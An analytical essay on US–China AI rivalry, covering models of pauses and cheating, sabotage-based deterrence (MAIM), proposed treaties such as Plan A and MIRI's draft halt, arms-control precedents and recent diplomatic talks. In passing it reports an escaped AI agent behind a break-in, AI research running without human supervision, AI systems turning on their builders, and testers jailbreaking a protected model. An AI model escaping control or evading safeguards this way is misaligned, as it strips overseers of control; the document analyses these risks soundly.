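Their result also depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning were worth 2, a 56% chance of it would be enough to tempt a cheat, so even a small head start might do. Greater danger works the other way, and with winning worth 1.5, no head start is enough once the risk is above one in three. (The paper prints a formula that would put this threshold at two in three, but its own stability condition gives one in three.)

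The same reasoning applies to joining an agreement. Aarne and Petrie say that a country with an 80% chance of winning the race might still prefer to sign. With their example figures it would narrowly refuse, because racing would be worth 8% more to it than the agreement. It would sign if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the trailing country offered concessions that made up the difference.

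They describe a related danger, though they do not account for the cost of monitoring or for a shrinking response window. If an agreement only monitors what chips are doing, each side keeps a huge stock of chips that it could switch to forbidden work overnight. If the agreement then ended, the race that followed could be faster and more dangerous than the one it had prevented. Chips designed to block forbidden jobs would avoid this. But a country that got around the controls would gain a larger lead, because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

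An agreement might survive a small violation if the cheating side had not gained a large lead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a while. The harder problem is that finding one secret data centre would make people wonder how many others there are.

### Restarting, sanctions and sabotage

Restarting development is the only response to cheating in Gan's model. A government can do this at home without anyone's permission, but then both countries are developing AI instead of only the one that cheated.

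Sanctions could punish a cheat without speeding up anyone's AI. In Gan's example, if a cheat caught in time also suffered sanctions worth 1, the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall from 32% to 22%. But if sanctions were the only response, they would have to hurt the cheat as much as losing its entire advantage would. They also take time to work, and a government that expected to dominate the world within a year might not care much about losing exports.

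The United States has already used up part of this threat by restricting chip sales to China. It could relax the restrictions during a pause and threaten to restore them if China cheated. Relaxing them would give China something to lose, but also more compute, which would shorten the response window.

Sabotage would stop the cheat's project instead of competing with it. If it worked and did not start a war, the world would be safer than after a restart. But it may be a weaker deterrent, because a country that expects to lose only the forbidden project may think cheating is worth a try. Suppose sabotage returned both countries to the pause, and the cheat lost only the 0.6 it had spent on extra development. The cheat would then get 1.9, compared with 1.0 from a joint race, and deterring it would take a 54% chance of detection.

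### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal to rely on sabotage is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. It argues that any great power would threaten to disable a rival's AI project rather than let the rival build a superintelligence that could overpower it. The paper calls the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed.

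MAIM is only loosely analogous to nuclear deterrence, because it threatens action before the superintelligence exists rather than retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it would delay superintelligence for some years, until governments could move to an agreement they could verify.

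*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. The paper describes this as the most likely way for one country to leap ahead of the others, and also as a likely way to lose control, because people would supervise very little of the work. The risk of losing control would give even that country's allies reason to worry. The proposal is therefore partly meant to prevent loss of control, although fear of a dominant rival is the main motive.

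A state would start with mild sabotage and escalate if the rival carried on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalation from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is easy to attack now because it needs data centres too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could delay the supply of the best chips for months or years.

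In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that something like it may arise by default. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make it more stable by telling each other which actions would provoke which responses. They also propose building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting rivals see more of what happens inside the data centres.

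### Can a rival see what it is supposed to stop?

A state can sabotage a dangerous project only if it knows about it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons to doubt that it would:

- Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model took American officials by surprise.
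- A breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report it.
- The work takes place in many laboratories, some with several sites.
- Spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing its technology, and may provoke it.

Arnold fears that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and attack China by mistake, or that it might fail to notice a new kind of model and act too late. Each side would also know that the other might strike on weak evidence, so each would have a reason to strike first.

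Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that greater transparency would reduce them. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published Arnold's criticism.) They are right that MAIM did not create the problem. Still, a government that mistakenly thinks it is behind can speed up its own work or attack, and MAIM makes attacking seem more normal.

### Are the red lines clear?

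David Abecassis, another critic, argues that intelligence recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it would take months to years, and that better monitoring would let governments draw earlier red lines. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has specified how destructive it would have to be, but rivals still seem unwilling to test the threshold.

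That example is less reassuring for AI, because an attack that shuts down the power grid is sudden and visible, while AI could take over AI research gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already have begun, since AI coding agents now do much of the engineering. Hendrycks and Khoja reserve the term for fully autonomous research, but a foreign government would have difficulty distinguishing that from research in which people still made a few of the decisions.

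### Would the threat work?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that a country would lose its project whether it gave the project up or suffered sabotage, so it might as well try. The calculation above illustrates this objection. Abecassis agrees that sabotage would not do enough harm to deter a determined rival.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja set a lower standard for MAIM. They say it would be useful even if a rival pressed on, because the rival would have to spend money protecting its project and might choose less dangerous methods. If the rival ignored every warning, other countries would at least know its intentions and could consider stronger measures. This is a reasonable case for MAIM as a way to slow a rival down, but the stronger measures would bring back the risk of war.

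Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise further doubts in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's summary, Wildeford and Delaney question whether a country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart, and whether governments have the foresight to act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that recursion could turn a small lead into a very large one. They also argue that intelligence agencies need little foresight to be ready, because they routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks.

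Wildeford and Delaney also point out that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say this does not matter, since the risk of sabotage deters a country whoever carries it out. But they also describe early sabotage as a way to warn a country that it has crossed a line. A country that cannot tell a Chinese cyberattack from a software fault, or from its own AI agents misbehaving, will not know it has been warned.

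MAIM may also conflict with other precautions. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to fortify their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. But the poor security that lets a rival disable a project may also let the rival steal the model. In Gan's simulation, the leader has more time to respond to a breakout when its discoveries are better protected. It would be strange to ask a laboratory to guard its models closely but leave its power supply exposed, though it could perhaps do so.

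### Would sabotage lead to war?

Rehman and his colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence, because a country that builds superintelligence alone is seeking total power. They expect other governments to adopt this view as they understand the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

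Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM would be difficult to establish because it works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A president who has never accepted that his country's data centres are legitimate targets will treat an attack on one as an act of war. They accept that racing also raises the risk of escalation, so this difficulty does not show that deterrence is worse than racing. They also mention the argument that years of stable deterrence could make AI harder to align with human interests, since each side would want systems that strongly favoured it over its rivals.

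Others doubt that a government would attack at all. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. But cyberattacks might not be enough to stop an AI programme, and missiles would mean attacking a nuclear power. They find it "hard to imagine" that China or the United States would go to war over activity that looked harmless. If they are right, the most severe threats of escalation are not credible, and a country determined to build superintelligence might go ahead despite them.

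However, Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw that its rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. By then an attack might come too late, and leaders would have very little time to check whether they were right. Rendall and colleagues also worry about Taiwan, which China and the United States could already fight over. An AI race would make the island's chip factories another reason to do so.

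## What agreements have been proposed, and how did similar ones fare?

Proposals for American and Chinese cooperation on AI range from promising to report accidents to replacing the race with a single international project. Most have a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements despite deep distrust. Some of those agreements lasted for decades. Others never took effect, or let one side cheat while appearing to comply.

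### Warning each other about accidents

Under the least demanding proposals, the two governments would only keep each other informed. Scott Bessent has suggested that they notify each other of AI incidents, and Barnett proposes that they exchange information about data centres and models. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, suggests an official dialogue on military uses of AI.

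During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to arrive. The following June the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a teleprinter link for emergencies. Neither had to give anything up, so neither had to verify the other's compliance. They used the hotline, which outlasted the Soviet Union, during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when Washington explained that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship.

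In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union added an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war, and to give notice of missile tests that would go beyond its own borders toward the other. The agreement had no inspections, and each government decided for itself whether an incident was serious enough to report.

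Governments are less forthcoming when they expect disclosure to bring only embarrassment. The 1971 agreement did not cover power stations, and in 1986 the Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. An escaped AI agent leaves no fallout for other countries to detect, and its own government may not know about it either, since OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face break-in to discover that its agents were responsible.

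A link is also useless if the other side does not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Sharing safety research

Rendall and colleagues cite the permissive action link, a coded lock that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, as their precedent for giving away safety research. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks at a public conference, and American officials hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. There was no treaty or inspection. The Soviet Union developed its own controls, but it is hard to tell from outside how much the American example influenced them.

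A country that receives shared technology has to trust it. In 2007 The New York Times reported that Pakistan suspected American-made technology in its warheads might contain a secret switch for disabling them. Chinese laboratories might be just as wary of American monitoring software.

A further problem is that safety research can make AI more capable, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Researchers concerned with safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method made models easier to direct and also good enough to sell as chatbots.

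*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, examines whether cooperating on research would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and work on shared protocols may be suitable. That seems right for verification, because both sides need to trust the same devices, and knowing how to monitor a data centre does little to help anyone train a better model. Tests for dangerous abilities look riskier, since a realistic test of whether a model can attack a power grid contains some information about how to attack one.

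### Limits that inspectors check

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and visited declared sites at short notice. Each side also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory was still making a permitted missile that partly resembled a banned one, so the Americans used X-ray equipment to tell the two apart.

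Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty are an encouraging precedent for tracking chips from the factory, but the treaty provided for only 13 years of them, ending in 2001. The US government says that Russia later tested and deployed a missile of the banned type, which Russia denies. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) calls the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on AI. START reduced long-range nuclear forces and had elaborate rules for verifying the reductions. A later treaty, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but the United States and Russia suspended them in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations, and the treaty expired in February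 2026.

So rivals can accept intrusive inspection, and it can work for decades, but it did not keep either treaty alive once relations had soured.

Most proposals for verified limits on AI would cap the compute used in training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains an early draft treaty that borrows principles from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

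### Bans that nobody inspects

A ban without inspectors is quicker to negotiate than one with them. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Two governments could turn that call into a treaty within months if neither had to admit the other's inspectors.

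The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, hiding much of it in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. According to Finke, no state has ever withdrawn from the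 convention, although the United States and Russia still accuse each other of breaking it.

The Soviet Union may have cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it mistakenly believed the United States was cheating too. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet organisation Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had merely hidden theirs better. Because the treaty did not provide for inspections, they had no way to check.

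The Soviet biological weapons programme also suggests that a shared danger does not always produce restraint. The programme continued after the leak at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens. It also produced smallpox, which could have spread back to the Soviet Union if used. Soviet leaders may have thought they could manage these dangers, and a government building superintelligence might think the same.

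### Handing control to an international body

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the mines. Inspectors would have had wide access, and no country could have used its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working.

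The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first. Under Baruch's plan it would have had to open its territory and abandon its own programme while the United States still had its bombs and knew how to make more. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

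China could make the same objection to a joint pause, which would leave American companies ahead.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was less ambitious and has survived. It inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them. Miotti and Wasil note that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has supported an AI body modelled on the agency. A single global AI project would be closer to what Baruch wanted. Finke thinks governments would be reluctant to create one because it could become powerful compared with any of its members.

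### Plan A: slow down, pause and restart

The most detailed recent proposal is a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, the group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

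Plan A is the scenario behind Gan's model of a pause. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. At first they stop all new training runs. After long negotiations they resume training under a capability limit that they raise together. In 2035 they pause frontier development at about the level of the best human experts, and in 2040 they restart it.

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China would each regulate their own companies and send auditors to the other country. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips and that the monitoring technology would take one to two years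 to prepare. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members disagreed about secret projects and are still very uncertain about them.

Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could spot dangerous work and governments could ban it. They would not publish the models themselves, because a secret project could use them.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says that the restart planned for 2040 could be postponed indefinitely if nobody had worked out how to make superintelligence safe. But the plan is designed to avoid a very long halt, because its authors expect any treaty to fail eventually, as the START treaties did after about thirty years. They also calculate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need somewhat more than a decade to become decisive.

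Since compute would keep growing under the agreement, a breakdown could start a much faster race. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" in response. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, within reach of the rival's forces. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose these data centres.

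The authors think there is a 5% to 20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

### What critics say about Plan A

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to firewood piled up inside a city. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes runaway self-improvement about five times faster. At that rate, self-improvement that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. For someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, the plan could make things much worse if it failed, while someone who already thinks catastrophe is almost certain has little to lose.

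Davidson also doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. By the logic of nuclear deterrence, a government that caught its rival cheating would hesitate to destroy the rival's data centres, because it would lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. China would have particular reason to hesitate. By 2040 in the scenario, it has more than half as much compute as the United States, but after the destruction it would have about a tenth as much, because each country could keep only a reserve matching its share before the deal.

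One of his suggested fixes is to let AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but letting AI decide when to strike would be at odds with the plan's aim of keeping AI under human control.

He leans towards freezing the number of chips instead and letting capability advance slowly through better software. Governments could easily add chips later but would struggle to destroy chips already in use. However, software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and models improved this way may be harder to oversee.

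Davidson also worries that Plan A would let China nearly catch up. But that prospect might persuade China to sign, and it lets Plan A avoid the objection that defeated Baruch's plan. An American negotiator may not be able to get a deal that China finds fair and that also preserves the American lead.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. Governments usually sign treaties to avoid such bargaining, and would be especially nervous about it if the next step were to destroy each other's data centres. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure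 to impose and would welcome a better procedure, but that even muddling through would be better than the present race.

The same essay questions whether China would think it needed such an intrusive deal, since China may not expect to fall behind. The author conceded in reply that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but noted that it would strengthen America's.

Other countries may not cooperate either. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would bargain over access and security guarantees. Friedman also argues that the AI 2040 plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places rather than sovereign states.

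Another objection is that governments able to physically monitor almost all AI chips could also monitor almost everything people did with AI. The author who replied said that Plan A would still work with much stronger privacy protection, but agreed that governments might switch to a more authoritarian version. Finally, Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, while in Gan's main example both countries would agree to a pause only until about month 19.

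### MIRI's draft: a halt that could last decades

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, wants to stop AI development before it reaches the level at which Plan A would pause it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would aim to include every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

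The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low by current standards, since DeepSeek used about four times as many operations to train its R1 model. People could keep using existing models.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days to reach 10²². The rule would therefore keep an unmonitored cluster from secretly completing a banned run in any reasonable time, but it would not prevent a run that needed approval.

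The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check, because better algorithms would make the cap less effective. Plan A would instead publish most research and ban dangerous techniques as they are discovered. Openness lets a dangerous method spread faster than secrecy would, but it also makes it easier to notice that someone has one.

An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would coordinate compliance checks, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips. Both countries could also use their own intelligence gathering. Sanctions would pressure countries that refused to join, and the coalition could disrupt their work if necessary.

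Scher and colleagues propose keeping the halt in place until superintelligence can be made safe, which could take decades. Finke reports that their conditions for ending it include scientific agreement that methods of controlling superintelligence work, strong protection against misuse, and a cautious global project under international monitoring. If the two powers had to agree that these conditions were met, either could prolong the halt by refusing to agree.

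The draft acknowledges that it would give up useful AI and the American lead, hurt companies and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. It also acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. It argues that the agreement is still justified because even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and it describes a staged version that would start with smaller steps.

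The AI Futures Project says this kind of halt might be better than Plan A. A long halt makes sense if the deal is stable and more capable AI would not help much with safety research. But the group thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade, and the race would then restart with the safety problem still unsolved. MIRI's researchers are more pessimistic about solving the problem quickly, so they have more reason to accept that risk.

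### A five-year agreement with an exit

In a paper presented at a workshop in July 2026, Finke starts from an agreement that caps training compute, as MIRI's does, and asks when governments should raise or remove the cap. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign the agreement.

The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. Any party could leave earlier because of "extraordinary events" if it gave four months' notice.

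The four months are based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to rival its members and starts building one. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members could be free of the cap by the time the building was finished.

Finke adapts the two-stage approach of the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits on harmful chemicals two years later. Finke considers AI development too fast for that order, and would impose limits on AI first and work out later when to lift them.

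Nobody yet knows how to write good conditions for relaxing the cap. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a later test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test might have relaxed the cap too early. If the treaty instead required a period without accidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident.

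Finke surveyed eight cases, including security and environmental treaties, and found none that specified what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. The treaties mainly set out how a dissatisfied state could leave. The table covers the security treaties from the survey that are most relevant here, plus the INF Treaty.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice to withdraw | What happened |
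|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many states do not recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | The Soviet Union cheated without withdrawing |
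| INF (1987) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START (1991) | 15 years | 6 months | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |

(Finke gives six months for the NPT, but the treaty itself says three.)

An exit clause makes an agreement easier to sign, and a state that can leave legally has less reason to cheat. But "extraordinary events" is a loose test for withdrawal. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, President George W. Bush cited possible attacks by terrorists and rogue states. A president who wanted to resume an AI race could easily cite something comparable.

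Finke acknowledges that a fixed end date would give companies time to prepare for a burst of development and something to lobby about. Under Finke's draft, a government that wanted to race could also spend five years rejecting every proposed condition and then refuse an extension, whereas MIRI's draft might allow a government that wanted the halt to continue to block its end.

Finke also says little about who would check compliance, leaving that to other researchers. The paper assumes that no country can switch off another's chips, so governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Katzke and Futerman think that motive is too weak when survival is at stake.

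### How good is the nuclear comparison?

Kokotajlo thinks the comparison with nuclear arms control understates the case for an AI agreement. He says a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to explode by accident, whereas under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. He also says a president might use superintelligence to become a dictator at home, which a nuclear arsenal could not make possible.

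Leaders' beliefs mattered in the nuclear case. Finke cites an estimate attributed to President Kennedy that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war, and argues that such fears made governments willing to accept inspections. Finke's design assumes that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly expressed anything close to that level of fear.

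INF and START are a poor guide to an AI agreement because governments owned the missiles they covered, and nobody used those missiles commercially. Companies own most AI chips and use them to serve customers, so a limit would have far more opponents and inspections would be more intrusive. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model in this respect, because its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. The Montreal Protocol also restricted profitable products, but manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals it banned, whereas frontier AI has no obvious substitute.

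AI changes faster than missiles did, which further weakens the INF and START precedents. A missile that inspectors counted in 1991 was much the same weapon ten years later, but the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls every year. The Washington Naval Treaty may be a closer match. It limited the size and guns of warships, and navies responded by designing more capable ships for their weight, building more ships of the less restricted types, and sometimes cheating. A cap on training compute would similarly encourage developers to improve their algorithms.

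Signs of danger from AI are also less clear. The critic who called Plan A half a deal points out that radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it. The equivalent warning for AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree about whether a system has begun to improve itself. This is a serious problem for any treaty that relies on quick retaliation, including mutually assured compute destruction.

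The hotline and the sharing of nuclear locks are better precedents for AI. Both depended on the fact that an accident in one country could harm the other, and that risk would be even greater with an AI system that could copy itself abroad. Neither required anyone to count weapons. Similar agreements on AI would still need some changes, because companies would have to tell their governments about accidents before the governments could tell each other.

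The Biological Weapons Convention is, if anything, more relevant to AI than to nuclear weapons, because biological research, like AI research, has many peaceful uses and can take place in ordinary buildings. The Soviet biological weapons programme is therefore a good reason to distrust any AI ban that nobody inspects.

Kokotajlo prefers a different precedent, the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. He expects Plan A to involve constant contact between hundreds of officials on each side, rather than a single treaty. The wartime allies worked together like this even while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project. But they had an enemy that was already killing their soldiers, and the partnership did not last long after the war. Japan surrendered in August 1945, and by the end of 1946 the two countries had failed to agree on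 the Baruch Plan.

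## What have the two governments agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of AI incidents. As of early December 2026, they had not agreed to limit AI development or to let each other check anything. Both governments have put some of their understandings in writing, but others are known only from one side's account.

| Date and place | Subject | How it is on record |
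|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | First official talks on AI | No agreed text |
| November 2024, Lima | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's written account |
| May 2026, Beijing | Starting new talks on AI | China's announcement |
| 20 September 2026, New York | First talks under President Trump, and a US proposal for incident warnings | Statements by officials on both sides |
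| 25–26 September 2026, Washington | A continuing dialogue and an incident channel | Separate written texts from both governments |
| 10 November 2026, New York | Exchanging methods of testing AI models | A US official's prepared speech |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions | A US official's spoken account |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The Biden administration and China decided in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese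 side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Chinese agencies that knew more about the technology, including the science ministry and the internet regulator, had only supporting roles.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Washington saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing security risks, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change. If so, the dialogue is vulnerable to disputes over other issues. In August 2022 China suspended its climate talks with the United States to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. If a similar dispute stopped the AI dialogue, the two governments would lose it when each was most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

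*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* calls the results of the Geneva talks modest. The most concrete step came six months later in Lima, where Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own account of the meeting.

The Lima statement rules out one dangerous use of AI, letting it launch nuclear weapons by itself. But it does not limit how capable AI becomes, and neither side can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check compliance. The statement was easy to accept because neither government had said it wanted to leave the launch decision to a machine.

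The Geneva talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Asia Society attributes this mainly to who had staffed them.

### Beijing, May 2026

Anthropic's powerful Mythos model seems to have revived American interest. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report from the week of Trump's visit to Beijing, alarm over Mythos in both capitals led officials to explore an emergency channel for AI. One person quoted in the report had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the Biden-era dialogue and found no interest, but said this had "all changed in the past few weeks". If that is right, fear of the technology helped restart the talks, though officials may have feared what hackers would do with Mythos rather than a loss of control.

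The two governments described the May summit differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, and does not mention AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said on 19 May that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, as Zhu (2026) reports in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*. The US government did not contradict the ministry, and by the summer it was preparing for talks.

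Expectations were low on both sides. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who thought the first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem but might lead to agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. In *China US launch AI dialogue*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She recommends narrower projects, including technical exchanges on testing AI, joint exercises on AI risks, shared terminology and a way to communicate about incidents.

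Some former American officials favoured the talks for a more competitive reason, arguing that discussing safety would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may help win over sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

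Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for economic policy, held the talks in Manhattan on 20 September. Less than two weeks earlier, Bessent had said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", as reported in The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. At the talks, Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

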